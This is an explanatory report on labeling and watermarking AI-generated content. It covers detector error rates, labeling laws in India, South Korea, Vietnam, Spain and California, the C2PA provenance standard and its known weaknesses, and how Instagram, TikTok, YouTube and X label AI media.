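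A high score can also be misread. "1 in 90,000" is the chance that unmarked text would produce such a count, not the chance that a particular suspect is innocent, which also depends on how common AI use is in the group and how many texts the institution checks. If a university checks 10,000 essays of about 200 tokens, 500 of which contain marked text, a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 400 marked essays and 95 unmarked ones. Nearly one in five flagged students would have submitted unmarked work.

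*TextSeal* (2026) uses a score like the one above instead of SynthID-Text's trained detector, partly because that detector depends on the texts used to train it. *TextSeal* warns that a false positive in a legal or regulatory case can amount to a wrongful accusation. A student who is wrongly flagged has little chance of getting a second opinion, because another company's detector can't read Claude's watermark.

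## Labeling laws in India, South Korea and California

India's rules and California's AI Transparency Act cover only images, audio and video. They leave out plain text, which is the hardest material to mark. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers everything a generator produces, including text. Officials or legislators changed parts of all three shortly before or after they took effect, so many published summaries are out of date.

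### India

India added its labeling duties to existing rules for *intermediaries*, the legal term for companies that store or pass on other people's information, such as social networks and hosting services. The Gazette of India (2026) published the amendment to the IT Rules on 10 February, and it took effect on 20 February. Companies had ten days to prepare, compared with about six months in China.

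The rules apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material created or altered by computer so that it looks authentic and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for real. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it also covers a convincing fake made by hand in an image editor. It doesn't cover cartoons, good-faith editing that leaves the meaning unchanged (such as colour adjustment or noise reduction), translation, accessibility features, or the illustrations in ordinary slides and training materials.

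Intermediaries that offer tools for making or sharing such material must use technical measures to stop users from making or spreading anything unlawful. This includes sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent, forged documents, and fakes that misrepresent a person's words or an event in a way likely to deceive. Lawful material, such as an advertisement featuring an actor's authorised digital double, needs a label. It is unclear whether a prominent label can make an invented speech by a politician lawful because it would no longer deceive anyone, a question that matters a lot to satirists.

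The label must be easy to notice, and audio must open with a spoken disclosure. As far as technically feasible, the file must also contain permanent metadata or another provenance mark, with a unique identifier for the system that made it. Intermediaries may not let users remove the label or the provenance mark. India has no equivalent of the Chinese procedure for obtaining a copy without a visible label, so a film editor has no lawful way to request unlabeled realistic footage from a service covered by the rules.

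The ministry's October 2025 draft required the label to fill at least 10% of the image, or the first 10% of an audio recording, but the ministry dropped this from the final rules, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. On a vertical video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, a full-width label would have been 192 pixels high, while China's standard requires letters only 54 pixels high. The final rules require only "prominent" labels, so filmmakers don't have to add a large banner, but inspectors have no minimum size to check against.

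Platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India have extra duties, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Before a post appears, the platform must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the post if either the user or the check confirms that it is synthetic. China's regulator, by contrast, says its rules don't require platforms to detect AI content.

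A user's answer is hard to check when the user lies and the file has no marks. The rules require "reasonable and proportionate" measures, but they also make the platform responsible for ensuring that no synthetic material appears without a declaration or label. No existing classifier can ensure that, and a platform that tried would label many genuine videos as synthetic.

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* lists the new limits, which apply to ordinary content as well as synthetic material:

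| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

A two-hour deadline for removing fake intimate images after a victim complains is sensible, since copies spread quickly. Three hours is much harder to justify for a government notice about a political video, because the platform has little time to check the notice and the uploader has almost no chance to object. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) warns that platforms may rely more on automated systems and remove parody, satire and political commentary.

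The amendment relies on section 79 of India's IT Act for enforcement and sets no fines for a missing label. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post as long as they exercise due diligence. A platform that ignores the labeling rules can lose this protection and may then have to defend itself in court over a user's deepfake. For a company with hundreds of millions of Indian users, that could be far more expensive than a fixed fine.

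The immunity rule also encourages platforms to remove too much. Under the amendment, a platform keeps its immunity when it removes content to comply with the rules, so it risks little by deleting a lawful joke. But it risks losing that immunity if it leaves an unlawful fake online for four hours after a valid notice. I think this imbalance is a more serious problem than the vague wording on labels, because the person whose joke is deleted has much less legal power than the person who wanted it removed.

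Platforms must also warn users that making or sharing unlawful synthetic material can lead to content removal, account suspension and, where the law allows, disclosure of their identity to the victim.

A correction in the Gazette of India on 26 February changed some references to criminal law but not the labeling duties. In August, the government listed the detection tools Saakshya and AI Vishleshak among its measures against deepfakes, along with SAHYOG, a portal for sending removal notices (*India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026)). An official told the Hindustan Times that the ministry was also considering a rule that would require platforms to follow its advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk legal action (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026)). Such a rule might let the ministry bring back a minimum label size by issuing a guideline.

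In November 2026 an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, challenged the duty to identify and block content automatically in the Delhi High Court. Jha (2026) reports in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court* that the official alleges Meta used the name and photographs of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords for blocking posts. The February amendment had strengthened one such duty by requiring large platforms to deploy tools that find sexual violence, child abuse and copies of material already removed, when previously they only had to "endeavour to deploy" them.

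### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024 and revised it on 30 December 2025, according to BABL AI's *South Korea's Revised AI Basic Act to Take Effect January 22*. The act is a general AI law that also promotes the industry, and one of its articles covers labeling.

Article 31 contains three duties, which the law firm Shin & Kim sets out in a guide:

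- A company that offers a product or service based on generative AI must tell users so in advance. It can do this in the terms of use or the contract. The same duty applies to "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as loan screening.
- The company must label the output as made by generative AI.
- If the output is a sound, image or video that is hard to distinguish from reality, the company must inform users in a way they can clearly recognise.

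The Act's enforcement decree lets a company meet the second duty with a machine-readable mark instead of a visible label, if it also tells the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. A cartoon generator can therefore put its mark in the metadata and show a short message on the screen. A voice-cloning service must make its disclosure more obvious. For artistic and creative works, the Act, like the EU's, allows a disclosure that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment of the work.

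These duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. According to another guide from Shin & Kim, the Act excludes users, whom it defines as people who receive such products or services. Someone who makes a fake video of a singer, crops out the label and posts the clip has no duty under Article 31. An advertising agency that uses another company's generator would probably count as a user too, whereas in the EU it would have to label its deepfakes. Article 31 also doesn't require a social network to label a clip it merely hosts.

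The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to TRT World. A company that fails to give the advance notice can be fined directly. If it fails to label its output, the science ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it if it ignores the order. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a local representative as grounds for a fine. Foreign companies need a representative if they have global revenue of at least 1 trillion won, Korean sales of at least 10 billion won or a million daily users in Korea. OpenAI and Google both meet this test. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue.

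According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, the ministry is deferring these fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Ordinary enforcement will therefore start no earlier than January 2027. The ministry has also published guidelines on generative AI and opened a help desk for companies.

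When South Korea's law took effect, a ministry official called watermarks "the minimum safeguard" against the abuse of AI. But IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government weakened the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes official documents in which the ministry aims for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". A grace period is reasonable for small firms that received the final text only weeks before the start date, but harder to defend for the largest AI companies, which already had to build similar marks for Europe. Because investigations are deferred, a lack of fines in 2026 does not show that companies are complying.

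### Vietnam and Spain

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images and video, and those who publish realistic fakes to disclose them, a division of duties close to the EU's. Spain is bound by the EU's AI Act but needs a national law to set out its own penalties, and its government proposed a bill in March 2025. According to the government's announcement, the bill would class poor labeling as a "serious" offence, with fines of €500,000 to €7.5 million or 1% to 2% of turnover, and keep the highest fines for banned uses of AI. Widespread press reports instead said the bill would allow fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for missing labels.

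### California

California's legislature has amended its AI Transparency Act twice. It passed the original law, SB 942, in 2024, to take effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules, and added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. SB 1000, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, changed several of the duties that had come into force eight weeks earlier.

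The original law required providers with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden label in generated images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of a visible one. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) shows that SB 1000 removes both the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label. Small providers in California now have the same basic duties as Google. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's bill analysis, *SB 1000*, lists this expansion among "various minor adjustments".

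The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, includes a finding that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust in a file's provenance. Such a conflict could arise if a user adds an "AI-generated" notice to a picture whose metadata records only a small AI edit. This finding may explain why the visible label was dropped, but the change also removes the part of the law that was easiest for ordinary viewers to use.

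As far as technically feasible, the hidden mark must now record:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the date and time
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and it must work with recognised industry standards. Cropping, resizing, colour changes and similar minor edits don't require a mark. The required information identifies the company and its system but doesn't include the user's name. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from the office of Senator Josh Becker, the law's author, says people will "in many cases" be able to find out who created a file. For individuals, this is true only if they agree to include their personal details. The release also gets the law's start date wrong by a day.

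Each provider must also offer a free public tool that checks whether its system made or altered a file. The tool must accept uploaded files and links, and other software must be able to use it without going through the provider's website. SB 1000 lets providers send users to a suitable third-party tool instead, which will help small companies. It also lets providers restrict access to prevent misuse.

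In August 2026, the month the law took effect, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies that passed the million-user threshold, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. This is a poor result because each detector only had to recognise its own company's marks, which is much easier than spotting AI images in general. Some of the missing tools may have appeared since.

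The next duties apply to other parties:

| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, let users inspect it and don't knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Don't knowingly offer a generator that fails to add the required marks |
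| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Add a hidden record of the device, date and time by default in newly produced devices |

From January, California law will bar large platforms from knowingly stripping Content Credentials, unless keeping the data isn't technically feasible. Eight platforms stripped them from the Washington Post's Sora video. Large platforms will also have to tell users when provenance data is available and name the generator if the data identifies it. The EU's AI Act has no comparable duty for platforms.

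However, a platform only has to look for data that follows widely adopted standards. If someone uploads a screenshot of the Sora video, the platform may find nothing, and the law doesn't require it to run a classifier or ask the user. A company's own watermark might survive the screenshot, but the platform probably doesn't have to look for it unless the watermark works with a widely adopted standard. California's system could therefore work well when people leave the marks in place, but it could do very little about people who remove them.

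The duty on model-hosting sites also goes further than EU law. It should make people less likely to come across a generator that doesn't mark its output. But anyone who downloads a model can still try to remove the code that adds the mark, and the hosting site is responsible only for what it knowingly offers.

The camera rule is meant for genuine footage. A witness who films police beating someone on a new phone in 2028 should have a record of the device and the time, unless they have turned the function off. The law doesn't require the record to include the witness's name or location, which could help the police identify them.

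Providers, platforms and camera makers that break the law face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that goes a year without a detection tool could owe about $1.8 million. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, but private individuals can't. SB 1000 also blocks lawsuits filed before it took effect over conduct that the amended law now permits, such as failing to offer visible labels.

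Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts AI designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people. Providers that falsely claim this purpose face a $50,000 penalty. SB 1000 also ends an earlier exemption for services that offer only their own films, television or streaming, but keeps one for video games.

California still requires visible labels in some cases. A separate law signed in September 2026 requires advertisements shown in the state to disclose AI-generated actors, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*.

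### Compelled speech and federal preemption

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. States can usually require businesses to include plain, uncontroversial facts in their advertising, as long as the requirement isn't too burdensome. Outside commercial speech, a law that dictates what people say generally has to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest, and few laws pass that test.

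Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire, raised the objection against a deepfake label in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In July 2024 he posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice. Two months later California enacted AB 2839, which restricted deceptive fakes about elections and required parodies to carry a notice that they had been manipulated, in text at least as large as any other in the video. Kohls sued, arguing that the state was forcing him to undermine his own parody.

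On 2 October 2024 the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law. He accepted that deepfakes pose real risks to elections, but found that a label of the required size could fill the whole screen and obscure the parody's message. He found the requirement too burdensome to pass even the more lenient test for commercial disclosures. He initially left the rule for spoken disclosures in audio-only content in place, but struck down the law under the First Amendment in August 2025.

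The ruling is a weaker precedent against the AI Transparency Act. A hidden mark doesn't cover the picture or interrupt a joke, and the company that runs the generator must add it whatever the message is. Providers could still argue that the state is making them attach statements to their users' speech. But a judge who objected to a notice filling the screen would have much less reason to object to a few lines of metadata, especially now that SB 1000 has removed the visible option. The new advertising law does require a visible message, but it is easier to defend because it regulates commercial speech.

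The federal government could also try to override state laws, which lawyers call *preemption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order can't repeal California's law by itself. The government would need a statute from Congress, a valid federal regulation or a win in court to override it.

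Congress has done little on labeling so far. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026) described federal action in June as limited in scope. The main federal law on deepfakes, signed in May 2025, bans publishing intimate images without consent and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't require AI labels. In late September 2026, while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign, AI executives met Trump in Washington to endorse industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Under California's AB 853, if a judge strikes down one provision, such as the platform duty, the others remain in force.

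## C2PA: signed records of where a file came from

From January 2027, large platforms in California must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. The best-known of these standards comes from C2PA. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that C2PA drew on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and on Project Origin, from the BBC and Microsoft. C2PA's records, called Content Credentials, can describe ordinary photographs as well as AI output.

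### How a record is built

A camera or program that supports the standard builds a record in five steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, such as which device or AI system made it, when, and what edits followed. C2PA calls these statements *assertions*.
2. It calculates a *hash* of the file, a short code that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes. The hash ties the record to this exact file.
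3. It lists all the statements, including the hash, in a *claim*.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.
5. It adds a *certificate*, in which an outside certification authority confirms whose key it is. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise secure websites.

To check the file, software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record and verifies the signature. It then checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, these authorities issue signing certificates only for products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. An older, interim list has accepted no new certificates since 1 January 2026, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page says software can still use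 it to check older content.

A record can become invalid when its certificate expires. To prevent this, C2PA (2025) lets an outside service add a trusted timestamp confirming that the record existed while the certificate was still valid.

The result of a check can be very short. A sample result in OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* reports a trusted C2PA record and gives the issuer ("OpenAI OpCo, LLC"), the model and the time of generation.

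### The IPTC source-type field

The entry that matters most for AI labeling comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media. Its Digital Source Type field has a fixed list of values for how someone made a piece of content. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) recommends these:

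| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | AI made the whole file, without existing media as its main input |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI added to, corrected or enhanced the content |
| compositeSynthetic | The file combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated |
| humanEdits | A person made the changes |

A program can write the same value in ordinary metadata or in a signed C2PA record. Ordinary metadata is simpler, but anyone can change the value without leaving a trace. IPTC recommends that generators use both, because some platforms read only one of them.

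The values can be imprecise in practice. In one of C2PA's examples, software uses AI to enhance an existing file and records the value for wholly AI-made media. In another, software uses AI to remove a tree from a photo and records the second value in the table. C2PA attaches each value to an action, so the value in the first example may describe only what the AI contributed. But a platform that reads the value without the rest of the history could label a retouched photograph as entirely AI-generated.

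### Recovering a stripped record

The standard can't stop someone from removing the whole record, as C2PA acknowledges in its security notes. As an optional backup, the company that makes the record can store a copy in an online repository, where software can look it up using the content itself.

One way to do this is to embed an identifier in the picture as a watermark. If a social network strips the metadata, a checker can read the identifier and request the stored copy. The other way is to calculate a fingerprint from features of the picture and compare it with the fingerprints in the repository. Both can tolerate small changes that would produce a completely different hash. But fingerprints find near matches, so a search could return the record of a similar photograph. C2PA recommends that a person review these results.

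C2PA doesn't run a central repository, so anyone checking a file must also find out where to look. Some services require the user to send the whole picture, while others need only the identifier. A journalist checking a leaked photograph would have good reason to prefer a service that needs only the identifier.

### One photograph from camera to magazine

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a street market with a camera that supports C2PA. A magazine editor uses a generative tool to remove a parked van, and the magazine publishes the result. Every program they use supports the standard, but a reader later changes the picture in an app that doesn't.

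| Stage | What happens to the record | What a checker reports |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera signs the time, its model and a hash of the photo | A valid signature from the camera and no edits |
| AI edit | The editing software keeps the camera's record, adds the AI edit and signs a hash of the new picture | A valid signature from the software, an AI edit and an earlier camera record |
| Publication | The magazine's system resizes the picture and signs a third record | A valid signature from the magazine's system and the history so far |
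| Reader brightens the picture | The app leaves the old record in the file without updating it | An invalid record, because the picture no longer matches the hash |
| Reader takes a screenshot instead | The new file has no record | No record |

The editing software can also store the coordinates of the area where the van stood, so that a checker can outline it for viewers. This is optional because some tools don't work with clearly defined areas.

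The magazine's readers have only the edited picture, so a checker can't recalculate the original photo's hash. It can show them that the editing software examined the camera's record and found it valid, but they have to trust the software to have checked the hash correctly.

The "invalid" result for the brightened picture is also easy to misread, because the checker would give the same result if the reader had added a burning car. It detects that someone changed the file without recording the change, but can't determine what they changed or why. If it finds the magazine's stored record through a watermark, that record describes the picture before the reader brightened it, so someone still has to compare the two versions.

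### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from a trusted signer is good evidence of who signed the record and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. The signer is usually a company or a product, such as a camera, rather than the person who made the file.

The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera can correctly sign a photograph of actors staging a riot or of an AI-generated picture on a screen. It also doesn't prove that the signer was honest. If a company signs a file after an AI edit and leaves the edit out of the record, the hash will still match. C2PA says its records don't show whether the provenance information is true.

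C2PA is less careful in its FAQs, where it says that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards. Adam Horshack demonstrated an easier way, which was to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid, while another approved checker reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

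Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, describe this case as part of a security analysis of the standard. They found several other weaknesses:

- Someone can replace a trusted timestamp without detection, because the signed data doesn't refer to it.
- The hash can leave out parts of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left out the location, so the researchers could insert a false one, and an approved checker displayed it without a warning.
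- Records can expire. A file from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA isn't ready for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They say that the Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard incorporate some of their suggestions, but that the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

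A signature from a company such as OpenAI is useful for an AI label even if the timestamp is imperfect, because the company has little reason to lie about which pictures its generator made. Such flaws matter more for a photograph in a murder trial, where someone may have a strong motive to attack the weakest part of the system. Engineers can fix the handling of timestamps and revoked certificates, but a signature can't show whether a photographed scene was staged.

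### Journalists, activists and unsigned pictures

The core standard doesn't attribute content to people or organisations, though optional extensions do. Even without a name, a record can reveal a lot, and C2PA's example of a signed photograph includes details of the camera, the location and a small preview of the picture. If an activist blurs a protester's face and the software keeps the camera's original record, the preview could still show the face. Records can also include an AI user's prompts, which C2PA warns may contain personal data.

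The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that people could lose control of their personal information and that others could use the system to suppress speech. A government might, for example, allow news sites to publish only footage with a named signer.

Checking a record can also create a privacy risk. The standard allows checkers to look for revoked certificates only by asking online about a particular certificate, and C2PA made this check optional because of privacy concerns. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that this is the wrong solution, because checkers could instead download a full list of revoked certificates, which would protect privacy better and catch cases like Nikon's.

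Apple chose a separate system, Apple Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a particular device or person, and that a failure anywhere in the editing history can go unnoticed. Apple Reference Image is an optional camera mode that signs the data at the sensor. Apple's cloud service then turns the data into a finished picture with Apple's signature. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, and that people can still photograph a screen.

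Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and its partners began building tools for trustworthy footage about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real recordings from Syria as fake. He welcomes Apple's feature but says it leaves some questions unanswered. A signed record may be an activist's best defence against claims that their footage is fake, but its details may also help the police find them.

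Many activists will therefore leave the records out, and others will have cameras that can't make them. Viewers may come to distrust their pictures as a result. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains why this problem is hard to avoid. If checkers treat a missing record as neutral, someone who strips the record from a fake loses nothing. To deter this, checkers would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, which would make sense only if genuine content normally had one. Even then, the rule would count against anyone who had removed a record for their own safety. As long as most genuine pictures have no record, treating a missing one as neutral seems better, even though it lets some fakes through.

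### Who uses the standard

Some large AI companies have gone furthest in adopting C2PA. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images in 2024 and now adds them to supported images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface. Its audio has a SynthID watermark but no C2PA record, according to an OpenAI help page. Google also adds signed records to Gemini's images. In a March 2026 test by Indicator, Pinterest could read OpenAI's records but not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the standard.

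Camera makers started earlier but have mostly offered the feature on expensive models. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to have it. Google brought it to phones with the Pixel 10 line, while Apple's new camera mode uses Apple's own system. That mode is optional, so it probably wouldn't by itself meet California's 2028 rule, which requires new devices to record provenance by default.

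Adobe has built Content Credentials into Creative Cloud, its set of programs that includes Photoshop. This matters because a camera's record is of little use to readers if the next program used on the file breaks it.

There is less evidence of regular use by news organisations, although the BBC helped to start one of the projects behind the standard. Sony announced a system in June 2025 that lets press photographers and editors verify signed pictures. At first it covered only still images, high-end cameras and selected news agencies, according to the *Content Credentials* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. None of this shows how many news pictures still have a record when they reach readers.

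Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally, without showing anything to viewers.

Membership figures make adoption look broader than it is, because members don't have to add records to anything. C2PA had more than 300 members in September 2025, and the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, had more than 6,000 by the end of that year, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*.

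Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in the March 2026 test its generator, Meta AI, marked images only with the IPTC field in ordinary metadata. This mark was machine-readable, and Instagram recognised some of the images, but there was no signature to verify that the mark was genuine. Meta has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for digitally signed metadata, so Meta AI may work differently now.

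C2PA's public list of approved products is better evidence of use than membership, but it has limits. SoftwareSeni, a consultancy, says the listed products have passed independent verification. But Golaszewski and colleagues say approval relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the source code or tests how the product works.

### C2PA and China's metadata standard

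C2PA's records and China's hidden labels cover some of the same facts, but China's are simpler and include more about distribution.

| Information | C2PA | China's GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | How AI contributed, using the IPTC values | How certain it is: AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected |
| Origin | Signer and software | Name or code of the AI provider |
| Reference number | Identifier for the record; a company can add its own number for the content | Provider's number for the content |
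| Time of creation | Included for AI-generated files | No field |
| Platform | Optional | Name or code of the latest platform and its number for the content |
| Earlier versions | Can include a chain of signed records | None |
| Protection against tampering | Signature required | Optional, with a method each company chooses |

Neither record can replace the other. A normal C2PA record doesn't have China's "AIGC" field, and a Chinese record is outside C2PA's system of certificates and trusted authorities, so a C2PA checker can't verify it.

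One file can probably satisfy both standards when a generator first creates it. According to Digital Policy Alert, China's guide for image files puts the label in XMP, a common metadata format. C2PA uses a separate container. The generator could write the Chinese label first, calculate a C2PA hash that covers it, and then sign the record. Checking the signed record would then reveal any later change to the Chinese label.

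When someone uploads the file to a Chinese platform, the platform has to update the Chinese label with its own details. This changes the file, so the C2PA hash no longer matches.

The platform could get around this by signing a new C2PA record that includes the old one as part of the file's history, but it would need the right software and a trusted certificate. Alternatively, the generator could leave the Chinese label out of the hash from the start. The platform could then update the label without breaking the signature, but a forger could too, as with the location on the Pixel phone.

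Copying the Chinese label into the C2PA record wouldn't solve the problem. CAWG's *Metadata Assertion*, an extension from a separate working group, can hold metadata that C2PA's own field no longer accepts. But the copy would be out of date as soon as a platform updated the original, and the Chinese standard, in Geopolitechs' translation, allows only one copy of the label per file. There appears to be no published test of a file with both records, so it isn't known whether Chinese platforms would keep the C2PA record.

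## What social media platforms label in practice

A signed record or a watermark helps ordinary viewers only if the platform reads it and displays a label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports more than 330 million labeled items on Instagram over 29 days in October 2024, with over a trillion views of those labels. Users clicked or tapped on the labels about 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 views, so almost nobody sees information that a platform puts behind a click. TikTok had labeled more than 3 billion items by July 2026, according to C2PA (2026).

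Neither figure comes with an estimate of how many AI-generated items the company missed. Outside researchers have tried two ways to fill this gap. Some upload AI-generated files and check which ones get a label, which tests how a platform handles files that mostly still have their marks. Others collect posts from the platform and judge which ones AI made. These posts are closer to what users see, but the researchers can also misjudge them.

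### The rules on four platforms

*Drowning in AI Slop* recorded the policies of Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X on 8 August 2026. The table adds later changes and details from the companies' own pages.

| Platform | What creators must declare | What triggers an automatic label | Where the label appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic AI-made images and video, and realistic-sounding audio | Meta's own AI tools and industry-standard marks | On the post if AI made the content, but only in a menu or description for some content, such as AI edits |
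| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people that AI generated or significantly edited | TikTok's AI effects, Content Credentials, its own watermarks and detection models | On the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered, and AI-generated music | YouTube's AI tools, Content Credentials and an internal detection system | On a Short or below a longer video if photorealistic, otherwise in the description |
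| X | Nothing in general, but paid creators must disclose AI-made war videos | X doesn't publish its methods | On the post |

Until recently, Instagram did not require users to declare AI use in still images. On a help page, Meta gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example that needed no label, and a realistic video of people at an outdoor market as one that did. This distinction was strange, since a fake photograph of an arrest can mislead people as easily as a fake video. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that the rules announced on 2 December also cover realistic images. Instagram will stop recommending undeclared realistic AI posts that it detects, and creators can ask for a review.

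Instagram also has a label for whole accounts that feature an artificial person. Outlook Business' *Instagram’s New AI Rule* reports that Instagram changed the wording from "AI creator" to "AI-generated profile" after users complained of discovering only later that a seemingly real person didn't exist. The old wording could also have described a human who makes videos about AI.

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* gives the most detailed examples. Creators must declare their use of AI to show a realistic tornado approaching a real city, or two real tennis players in a match that never took place. They don't have to declare it for someone riding a unicorn, a beauty filter, dubbing in a clone of their own voice, or a backdrop that makes a parked car appear to move. Creators who repeatedly fail to declare AI use can have their videos removed or lose their share of advertising revenue.

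YouTube introduced a system for detecting AI content in May 2026. If a creator doesn't say whether a video uses AI and the system finds significant photorealistic AI content, YouTube adds the label itself. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* doesn't explain how the system works or how often it is wrong. In the same update, YouTube moved the label for photorealistic AI content in longer videos from the description, where Washington Post reporters had found it in October 2025, to directly below the player.

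TikTok shows its own labels on the post, but it also lets creators disclose AI use in a caption or hashtag. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) found such hashtags in long descriptions that viewers had to expand. A creator can therefore follow TikTok's rule with a disclosure that most viewers don't see.

X requires the least disclosure from its users. It bans some kinds of deceptive synthetic media and offers a "Made with AI" label, but most people don't have to use it. Its first disclosure rule came in March 2026, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. Creators who post undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. X finds violations through generators' metadata or Community Notes, the corrections that users write under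 posts, according to 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage*. The rule reduces the financial incentive to post fake war footage, but it doesn't apply to people who post it for political reasons and earn nothing from X.

X may soon label more AI content on its own. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of automatic labels that explain how a post used AI and why X flagged it. Creators could dispute the specific reason, and X could use their answers to train its detection system.

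### When Meta labeled real photographs

Meta's experience in 2024 shows how labels can go wrong. Meta had been under pressure over an altered clip of President Biden posted to Facebook by a user in May 2023. Its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, recommended labeling misleading media rather than removing it. In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts across its apps "Made with AI" whenever it found an industry-standard AI mark or the user declared AI use.

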